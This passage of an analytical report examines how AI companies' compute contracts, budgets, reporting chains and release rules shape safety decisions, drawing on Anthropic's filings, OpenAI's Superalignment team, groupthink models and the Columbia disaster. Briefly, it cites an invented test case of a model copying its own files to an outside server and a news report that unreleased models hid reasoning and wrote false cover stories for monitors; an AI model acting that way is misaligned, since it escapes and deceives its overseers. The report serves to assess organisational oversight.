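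Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 251 per cent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 per cent in the third. These figures make it harder to say that Anthropic is buying chips only because its rivals do, but they don't prove that the next $100 billion of chips will pay for itself.

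To tell herding from calculation, an assessor needs the company's own demand forecast and its date. A forecast written after a rival announced its budget looks like a justification. A spending plan that grew when a rival's did, while customers' orders stayed the same, also suggests herding. Evidence against herding would be that the company once held its budget steady while rivals raised theirs, or that its board kept a manager who declined to follow the others and turned out to be wrong. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* compares an early version of Anthropic's plans with Stargate, the $500 billion building programme of OpenAI and its partners. Similar totals are weak evidence of herding, though, because two companies with the same customers and suppliers might well reach them independently.

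### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that an American company publishes before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the contracts for computing power one by one. These are six of the largest:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
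|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years from each lease's start | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
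| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |

The Amazon figure is a minimum, and Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Observer reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion by 10 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045.

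According to the prospectus passage quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is up from the $1.25 billion a month agreed as of May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic can cancel this contract. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counts it among the deals that Anthropic cannot cancel. Tom's Hardware says either side can leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, and CNA and Bloomberg describe a similar right in earlier versions. If they are correct, only about three months' fees, or $9.3 billion, will be locked in at any time after March, and the company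 can decide again each month whether to spend the rest.

Of the $895.4 billion in spending that Anthropic had disclosed by 2 November, $213.8 billion could still be avoided or depends on conditions not yet met, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), from the investment blog AdValorem. An assessor should ask for this division first, because the total mixes money the company must pay with money it may not have to pay.

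### Why the bills should not decide a release

Suppose a company owes $3.1 billion a month for computing power, and its safety head asks for two more months to test a finished model. The company will owe $6.2 billion for those months whether or not it releases the model. That money is a sunk cost, so a colleague who objects that the delay would waste $6.2 billion of chips is wrong to count it in *D*, the cost of delay.

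*D* does include the profit the company loses because customers get the model two months later, perhaps $800 million. In the meantime, the company can use the chips to serve customers on older models, train the next model, or run the missing tests.

The bills do matter if a delay could leave the company unable to pay them. Suppose a company has $4 billion in cash, its costs exceed its revenue by $1 billion a month, and the new model would close that gap. It could survive a two-month delay, but a six-month delay would ruin it, at a cost equal to the value of the whole company. Limited liability adds to the pressure to release, because shareholders of a nearly bankrupt company have little left to lose, so a gamble on an untested model looks better to them than it would have a year earlier.

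Anthropic was far from that point in late 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's cash at $131 billion, and *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reported that the share sale would bring in about $79.4 billion more. The total is almost three times what its computing contracts require in the year to September 2027, without counting revenue. An executive who said the company had to release a model that month to pay for its chips would have been wrong.

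The margin could shrink. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, while third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year. The Los Angeles Times notes that many customers can stop spending at any time, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. On the day the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The cash makes that promise easier to keep for now, so it will be better tested if revenue stops growing while costs keep rising.

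Funding can also depend on spending. Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity. Releasing a model late would not in itself stop the lending, but building data centres more slowly might. The contract therefore puts pressure on Anthropic's decisions about expanding computing capacity, and only indirectly on its decisions about releasing models.

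Before a company signs a contract with a ten-year minimum payment, it can still choose not to spend the money. Signing raises the revenue it will need in each of those years, which makes any long delay in releasing a model more expensive. An assessor can ask whether anyone worked this out before the company signed. The most useful document would be a forecast of how many months the company could go without releasing a new model and still pay what it owes. If no one made that forecast, the directors approved the contract without knowing how it might affect later safety decisions.

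### Continuing because one has already begun

People often let sunk costs influence what they spend next. In *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some chose the division themselves, while others read that a predecessor had chosen it. The students then learned how the division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Those who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while every other group gave the division chosen earlier less than $10 million.

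Researchers call this escalation of commitment. Staw explained it by people's wish to justify their earlier choices, but it can also be rational for the individual. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut showed in 1989 that a manager may protect her reputation for a while by continuing a failing project at the company's expense, because cancelling it would reveal that her original information was poor.

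Carrying on with a project is sometimes right. If a half-built data centre needs another $2 billion and will then earn $3 billion, the company should finish it even if it has already wasted $5 billion. The assessor checks whether anyone compared only the remaining costs with the remaining benefits. It helps if that person did not sign the original contract, and if the people who did sign wrote down at the time what result would make them cancel. Anthropic has the right to leave the SpaceXAI deal in early 2027, which would be a natural time for its directors to do such a review. Renewing without one would be a bad sign, even if the chips turn out to be worth the money.

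### Lobbying for chips

A company that buys computing power then has to divide it among its teams. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this kind of problem in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988). Senior managers need information from their staff to make good decisions, but the staff care about the outcome, so they spend time building a case when they could be working.

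Suppose two research heads share 1,000 chips, and each can spend a day a week arguing for more. If only one does, she gets 600. If both do, they get 500 each, the same as if neither had argued, and the company loses two days of senior researchers' time every week. Neither will stop alone, because she would then get 100 fewer chips.

The lost time is probably a smaller problem for safety than the risk that a safety team loses the argument to a product team. That may happen even with a fair-minded boss, because people get so little credit for preventing disasters.

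Anthropic's circumstances make this kind of competition likely. According to Tom's Hardware, the company treats computing power as one shared pool, says that customers consistently want more than it has, and does not disclose how it divides that pool. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. At most 27 per cent of that went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

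Managers can reduce lobbying by limiting their own discretion, for instance by fixing each team's share in advance or refusing to hear appeals. Milgrom and Roberts accept that managers who do this also lose some honest information. An assessor can check records of how many chip-hours each team requested and received, and how long it waited, especially in the month before a launch. It is reassuring if managers refuse the safety team no more often than other teams, though a team that expects to be refused will ask for less.

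### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a fixed share of this kind. It set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

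Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20 per cent. Fortune's sources may have had grievances, but Leike complained about shortages under his own name, and usage logs could confirm or refute the rest. If the team had to request chips it had already been promised, the promise had not spared it from lobbying for them.

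Fortune's sources also described confusion about how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The promise might mean 20 units spread over four years, or 20 units every year, 80 in total. Many outsiders probably took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would use. If its total use doubled annually from 100 units, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and a fifth of that is 300. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise with 20 of those 1,500 units, or about 1.3 per cent.

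An assessor who finds such a promise should record what the percentage is a share of, what period it covers, and who measures it. The assessor should then compare the promise with the logs for each quarter, because a company that plans to deliver most of the chips in the fourth year can miss its target for three years without technically breaking the promise.

### Counting the money and people that go to safety

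The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also reports that research and development driven by AI took about 12 per cent. If that week was typical and Anthropic's research and development category matches the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, safety work used about $360 million of computing power in the first half of the year, or roughly 4 per cent of the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure.

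Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is a promise, Anthropic's is an estimate of actual use, and they are shares of different totals. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic cares less about safety. Computing power is also a poor measure of some safety work. A person who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception uses almost no computing power, while a single large training run uses an enormous amount.

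The estimate is self-reported and covers one week. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these. They should start by checking which projects Anthropic counted as safety and whether safety's share falls in the weeks before a launch.

Headcounts are even harder to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working mainly on AI's long-term dangers had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count depended on his own view of who belonged in that group.

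Companies reply that much of their safety work happens inside product and research teams, where such counts miss it. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it said it was integrating the members into its wider research. The argument is reasonable, because the engineers who train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon may well belong to a general training team, and moving them to a safety department could make their work worse. But it does not account for people who left the company. It is also hard to disprove, because almost any work that makes a model more reliable can be described as safety work, including work the company would do anyway to please its customers.

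The assessor can test the reply by picking twenty of these uncounted people at random and checking what they worked on last month. The assessor can also check who sets their goals and whether a product head can move them to other work in the week before a launch. If the company is right, most of them will have spent substantial time on safety, and their managers will have protected that time.

A safety budget does not include the revenue a company gives up by holding a model back. Nathan Calvin, who criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, cited the company's $500 billion of computing deals and its heavy spending on faster AI research as part of his evidence against it. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to the Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations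 left the company little choice in several cases. He also argues in his review of the S-1 that Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety when addressing investors.

An assessor can estimate what such a delay cost by asking for the sales forecast the company made before deciding to wait. A delay that cost $2 billion in expected profit is much stronger evidence of commitment than one that happened when the company had too few chips to serve the customers anyway.

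## Following a warning from the engineer to the chief executive

When a safety team finds a serious flaw in a model, the finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the release. In a large company, it usually has to pass through several managers first, and each may have a sensible reason to drop it, soften it or delay passing it on.

### How a warning shrinks

Suppose an engineer's report has to pass through four managers to reach the chief executive. If each manager passes it on intact 80 per cent of the time, it arrives intact 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of the time, so the chief executive misses most warnings even though each manager is fairly reliable. Removing two managers would raise the figure to 64 per cent. Adding a second route through four other people would raise it to 65 per cent, but only if the two groups don't tend to drop the same warnings.

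Managers can also weaken a warning as they pass it up, until it no longer affects the decision. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10 per cent, and each of four managers cuts the estimate by a fifth because engineers tend to exaggerate. The chief executive hears 4.1 per cent and, if the company's limit is 5 per cent, approves the model. One such cut might have been wise, but each manager made it without knowing that the others had too.

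Because so many warnings get lost, the absence of one is a poor reason for the chief executive to approve a release. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw that an engineer has reported. If no warning about a particular model reaches her, the chance that it has such a flaw falls only from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent.

### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Managers often cannot tell whether a subordinate has worked carefully, so they compare his conclusion with their own impression. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. This can happen even when the supervisor wants the truth, because the incentive to conform comes from her attempt to reward effort.

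In a simple example, a tester has to say whether a model is safe, when safe and unsafe are equally likely. If he tests it properly, he is right 80 per cent of the time. His boss's own impression is right 70 per cent of the time, and she pays him a bonus if his report matches it. He will match her half the time if he guesses, and 62 per cent of the time if he does the work and reports honestly. So the bonus rewards testing as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. Once he knows, he can match her every time without testing.

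She is then worse informed than she realises. When two honest opinions like these agree, they are right 90 per cent of the time, so his agreement will make her feel 90 per cent sure. But if he is only repeating her view, she should be 70 per cent sure.

Senior people often make their views easy to guess. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sent AI staff a memo in February 2025 urging them to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products". A tester who read the memo would have known which results were welcome, though nobody has shown that it changed any.

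Prendergast found that a company may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and honest reports. Whoever is right, a company can take the simpler precaution of having the tester file a written conclusion before any executive gives an opinion. The dates on the documents will show whether it did. A reviewer can also check what happened to the pay and promotion of people whose reports contradicted a view their boss had already expressed.

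### How a whole group can stop believing bad news

Unlike a yes man, who knows the truth and hides it, some people stop believing the truth, and their colleagues can make this more likely. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe symptoms he found in disastrous government decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, including an illusion of invulnerability, pressure on dissenters and self-censorship. Later researchers criticised his reading of those episodes. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) examines when this kind of denial could be individually rational. In its model of collective denial, each member of a group finds it easier to discount bad news because the others do.

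In the model, each member of a group decides whether to work on a joint project. His effort, *e*ᵢ, is 1 if he works and 0 if he doesn't. Later he receives

θ[α*e*ᵢ + (1 − α)*e*₋ᵢ]

Here θ is the value of the project, *e*₋ᵢ is the average effort of the other members, and α is the weight of his own effort in his payoff. The rest, 1 − α, depends on the others' effort. Working reduces his payoff by *c*.

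Before anyone decides, everybody sees the same news about the project, either good (θ is high) or bad (θ is low). A member can accept bad news or persuade himself that it was good. While he waits for the outcome, he enjoys the prospect of a gain or dreads a loss, and this feeling is worth *s* times the payoff he expects. Hopeful beliefs are therefore pleasant in themselves, but they can lead him to work on a project he should abandon.

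Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Let θ be 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, with good news coming 80 per cent of the time. Let α be 0.2, *c* be 1 and *s* be 0.25, and assume that self-deception takes no effort. After bad news, a member's total, counting feelings, depends on what he and his colleagues do:

| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| He faces it | 0 | −10 |
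| He denies it | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If everyone accepts the news, nobody works and everyone gets zero points. Someone who alone denies it loses 1 point by working and 2 more later, but gains 2.5 from hope in the meantime. He ends up half a point worse off than if he had accepted it, so he has no reason to deny it.

If his colleagues deny the news, they carry on working, and he loses 8 points from their work whatever he does. If he faces the facts, he also dreads that loss, which takes away another 2. If he joins in the denial, he loses 1 point by working and the full 10 from the failure, but gets 1.5 back in hope, so denial now leaves him half a point better off. His hope is weaker than the lone denier's because he knows that he habitually suppresses bad news, so when he remembers good news, he is only 80 per cent sure of it.

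So each member does best by copying the others, and the same group could settle on either realism or denial. Denial leaves everyone 9.5 points worse off after bad news, but nobody gains by being the only one to stop. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Denial spreads here because the colleagues' mistakes hurt him. If θ were +2 after bad news, he would gain 1.6 points from colleagues who carried on regardless, so he would have less reason to deny the news. An example is a sales team in a mild recession, where the members' excessive optimism still brings in money for everyone. Bénabou warns that the optimism that helps a new company get started can become dangerous once the company takes on projects that could end in disaster.

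Denial is also more likely when people's payoffs depend heavily on one another's work. If α were 0.7 in the example, a member's payoff would depend mostly on his own work, and he would do better to face the news even if everyone else denied it. Shares that staff cannot sell and skills that few other employers want make denial more likely, because they tie staff more closely to the company's results. A company that pays its staff in shares to align their interests may therefore make them less willing to hear that it is in trouble.

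People are most affected by the denial of those whose mistakes can hurt them most. A junior engineer can lose his job because the chief executive is overconfident, but his own overconfidence does the chief executive little harm. Subordinates therefore tend to adopt their leaders' beliefs but have little influence on what their leaders believe. In Bénabou's model workers actually agree with the boss, whereas in Prendergast's they only pretend to.

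The model also shows why a group might protect dissenters and later want to silence them. Before any news arrives, a member in the example can expect to be 2.7 points worse off on average if the group denies bad news than if it faces it. Part of that loss comes in good times, because people who know they suppress bad news cannot fully trust good news. Everyone would therefore agree in advance to protect anyone who speaks up.

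Now suppose the news was bad, everybody denied it, and they have already done the work. A dissenter who proves them wrong cannot recover the 10 points each will lose. She would only replace 1.5 points of hope with 2.5 points of dread, making each of them 4 points worse off. They would all prefer her to keep quiet, so a protection they can withdraw at that stage is worth little. A protection they cannot withdraw also discourages denial from the start, because people expect the truth to come out.

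Bénabou assumes that everyone sees the same news, gets pleasure from hope, and can partly control what they remember or pay attention to. He also assumes that people know this about themselves, although he shows that denial becomes easier if they don't. In another version of the model, people who dislike risk avoid learning the news, and nobody distorts a memory.

Experiments support the idea that people resist bad news. In a study by David Eil and Justin Rao, people who learned how they ranked for intelligence or looks adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and about the right amount after good news. But when Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied the mechanism in a whole company. The model allows both realism and denial in the same conditions, so a single company's behaviour cannot refute it. A fairer test would compare many companies to see whether those whose staff have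 the most at stake are slowest to accept bad news.

Bénabou suggests telling yes men from sincere deniers by what they do in private. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold although they could have. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the market. The Enron employees and the mortgage managers seem to have believed what they told others. Staff at an AI company who praise a model's safety in meetings but sell their shares or privately warn their friends probably don't believe what they say.

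### The pictures nobody took of Columbia

NASA launched the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered the wing through the hole and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the organisational causes as much weight as the foam.

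NASA had time to investigate. Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Four days into the mission, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha e-mailed the Johnson Space Center to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but nobody replied. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists this among eight missed opportunities the board identified.

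Satellites might have photographed the damage. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, maintained she never received a formal request for pictures, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). The New York Times (2003) adds that she had heard somebody wanted them and spent much of 22 January trying unsuccessfully to find out who. Rocha was working in the room where the middle managers handled engineering problems. That same day, NASA managers withdrew an image request that had already reached the Defense Department. Rocha later said he regretted not speaking up at a meeting of Ham's team.

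If Ham's account is right, a manager was looking for a warning that an engineer wanted to give, but the warning still didn't reach the manager. An executive who sincerely invites employees to raise concerns may likewise never hear them.

NASA's rules for getting the pictures made this worse. In testimony published by SpaceRef, NASA explained that the imaging agency would have helped if NASA had called the matter urgent, but that NASA had no basis for doing so. The pictures were the most obvious way to find out whether it was urgent. An AI company makes the same mistake if it requires proof that a model is dangerous before it gives the safety team time to test it. Furniss reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, blamed bureaucracy for NASA's failure to accept an offer of images, but that nobody knew whether the images would have changed the outcome.

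The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also asked people at NASA whether they felt undue pressure to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004. Several senior managers answered with a definite no, but the workforce described considerable pressure and growing worries about safety. The board concluded that the evidence supported the workforce. More than half of the slides in the space station programme's monthly briefings to NASA's head were typically about how many days of slack remained before that date, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

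Bénabou opens his paper with the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's remark about NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking", and the senior managers' answers do look like denial. But his model predicts that leaders' beliefs spread to the workforce, and many employees didn't share the managers' confidence. Rocha's silence at the meeting looks more like reluctance to contradict superiors than denial. Still, the board called the attitudes of both managers and engineers "clearly overconfident", so some of the optimism had probably spread.

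The board's method is easy to copy. The board asked senior managers and staff the same question, found that their answers conflicted, and used documents to decide between them.

### Tracing one warning on paper

To see where a warning gets lost, it helps to put every written version of it in order. Here is an invented example:

| Date and writer | Wording |
|---|---|
| 3 March, engineer | "In 12 of 100 tests the model copied its own files to an outside server. Do not release until we know why." |
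| 5 March, team leader | "The model moved files unexpectedly in some tests. We recommend two more weeks of testing." |
| 9 March, head of safety | "One open issue on file handling. Investigation continues." |
| 11 March, head of research | "Safety testing nearly complete. No blocking issues." |
| 12 March, slide for the chief executive | "Safety: green" |

The team leader left out the number of failures and the outside server. The head of safety left out the request for two more weeks, so the head of research saw no reason to delay the launch. Nobody in the chain told an outright lie, and each version was a fair summary of the one before it. The change is obvious only when someone compares the first version with the last.

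The assessor should start with the engineers' messages, test logs and bug reports, because the chief executive's inbox contains only the warnings that reached it. The assessor should choose warnings at random and include some that proved to be false alarms, because a company may handle a famous warning well and ignore most others. For each warning, the assessor should record how long it took to reach someone with the power to act, whether it still included the engineer's original estimate and request, and whether the engineer got an answer.

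If the chief executive read the engineer's own words and gave dated reasons for going ahead anyway, the warning got through, and any fault lies in her judgement or her incentives. For example, some testers felt that OpenAI's sycophantic update was slightly off, and the company considered their doubts but gave more weight to favourable numbers. The emails that OpenAI executives received in 2026 are another real case to trace, and the later assessment of that company examines them. A company that has no written warnings from several releases in a row is more worrying than one that has dozens, because no large engineering project goes that smoothly.

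### Leaving or speaking up

An engineer whose warnings go unanswered can keep complaining or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these choices voice and exit. Exit is simple, but managers learn little from it about what is wrong. They learn more when people complain, though complaining takes effort and can make enemies. Loyalty gives people a reason to stay and argue. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics.

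In Bénabou's model, someone who can easily find another job suffers less from colleagues' mistakes, so she finds it easier to acknowledge them. While they stay, employees who could easily leave may therefore give a company its most honest warnings.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

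Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that company documents with his signature gave OpenAI that power. OpenAI released former staff from the promise that month. The threat may have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, since the company had no reason to use it against people who stayed quiet. While such agreements are in force, outsiders also cannot tell whether a former employee is quiet because she is content or because she is afraid. An assessor should therefore read every exit agreement and check whether the company can stop a former employee from selling her shares.

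In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mainly cover illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important.

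A hotline gives a warning a second route, like the one that raised its chance of getting through from 41 to 65 per cent in the earlier example. How much it helps depends on who answers it. If calls go to the managers who ignored the first warning, it adds very little.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

People continued to leave in protest. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), citing a June 2025 Axios report, counted at least ten people, several of them senior managers, who had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described more warnings in February 2026, when OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. Not every departure was a protest, and one Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

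Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he used his resignation to call on other staff to rethink their work. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

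If that is true, the warnings had already reached the top. Sam Marks, another Anthropic researcher, told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman had publicly acknowledged to a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as their makers intended.

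These statements are hard to explain if warnings get lost on the way to executives or if everyone in the company denies the danger. Better reporting lines will not help much if executives already believe the warnings and go ahead for other reasons. But executives can fear AI in general without knowing about a particular flaw. An executive may think that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and still not have heard that this month's model copied its files to an outside server.

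When worried staff leave, the remaining workforce can be more confident on average even though nobody has changed their mind. Selective hiring can have the same effect. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and the other 80 put it at 1 per cent, so the average is 2.8 per cent. If half of the worried group and a twentieth of the others leave each year, the average among those remaining falls to about 1.6 per cent after two years. Someone reading staff surveys could mistake this for growing confidence among individual researchers. To avoid this mistake, the company should track the same people's views over time, including those of people who leave.

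### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the broadest account so far of staff fears at the two companies. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

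According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted to keep the best models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

According to the sources, researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry more. Both could be true if senior researchers worry more than the executives above them, or if employees judge executives by their decisions and Marks judges them by what they say in private.

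OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that restricting a model to internal use does not remove the danger, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even at a cost to its own business. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal models, because a model that only staff can use may still escape from a test or damage the company's own systems. But neither company said whether its executives hear what their researchers tell them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also noted that the article included no response from executives to the claim about profit.

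Two dozen sources show that the fear exists, but not how common it is, because they chose to talk to a reporter and worried people have more reason to do that. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1 per cent held these views, Mills could still have found 100 people to interview. Other employees may also be worried but stay silent because they could lose their jobs for talking to the press.

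Some retellings made the claim stronger. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* reported that staff "accuse management" of putting the race ahead of safety, whereas Mills had written that staff feared executives would choose profits. Warnings tend to become weaker as they move up through a company, and press retellings can make them stronger, so an assessor should go back to the earliest version in both cases.

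The Columbia board also relied on frank, off-the-record statements, but it could compare them with some 30,000 documents. An assessor with access to an AI company could likewise check what people say against the company's records. She could ask all employees, including executives, and everyone who left in the past two years for an anonymous estimate of the chance that the next model will cause serious harm, and publish how many replied. If the engineers' typical answer is 10 per cent and the executives' is 1 per cent, either the warnings aren't reaching the executives or the executives don't believe them. She should be able to tell which by following a few warnings through the records.

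## Checking how separate judgements become one release decision

A warning that reaches the people in charge is still only one opinion among several. Before a release, somebody has to combine the views of the safety team, security team, lawyers and product managers into a single yes or no. The rule for combining them affects which mistakes get through, even if every reviewer is competent and honest.

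### Three reviewers and three rules

People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the number of each kind of mistake depends partly on how an organisation arranges its judges. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects alone, so a project that one person rejects may still go ahead if another approves it. AI companies are in a similar position when several of them can each release a similar model.

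Suppose three people review a new model independently. Each passes a safe model 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 51% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10% | 90% |
| Any one may approve | 49% | 99% |

Suppose three reviewers judge a model independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of approving it if it is unsafe. If all three must approve, the chance that an unsafe model passes is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If one approval is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, because the model is blocked only when all three reject it. Under majority rule, at least two must approve, so the chance is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 per cent.

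A stricter rule stops more unsafe models but also blocks more safe ones, so the best choice depends on how common unsafe models are and how bad each mistake is. If one model in ten is unsafe, moving from majority rule to unanimity would stop about 10 more unsafe models and block about 346 more safe ones across 1,000 models. The move is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is more than 36 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

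In the earlier example of the rushed release, a delay cost the company $30 million, while a flawed release cost it $1 billion and outsiders another $10 billion. The company's own loss from a flawed release is 33 times the cost of delay, so it would choose majority rule. The total loss is 367 times the cost of delay, so requiring unanimity would be better for the company and outsiders taken together. A company can therefore have able, honest people judging its releases and still set a decision rule that is too lax for the public.

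Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also studied how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when every extra evaluation uses resources. An extra reviewer may also make the others less careful. If each of the three reviewers relies on the other two and passes half of the unsafe models, requiring unanimous approval lets through 12.5 per cent of them, which is worse than majority rule among careful reviewers.

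Each rule also implies a different refusal rate. If one model in ten is unsafe, reviewers like these would refuse about 54 per cent of models under unanimity, 18 per cent under majority rule, and 6 per cent if one approval were enough. If a company requires everyone's approval but has never refused a model, an assessor should ask why. There may be a good reason, such as reviewers who are much more than 80 per cent accurate, or engineers who fix most flaws before the formal review.

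### Three signatures on one test report

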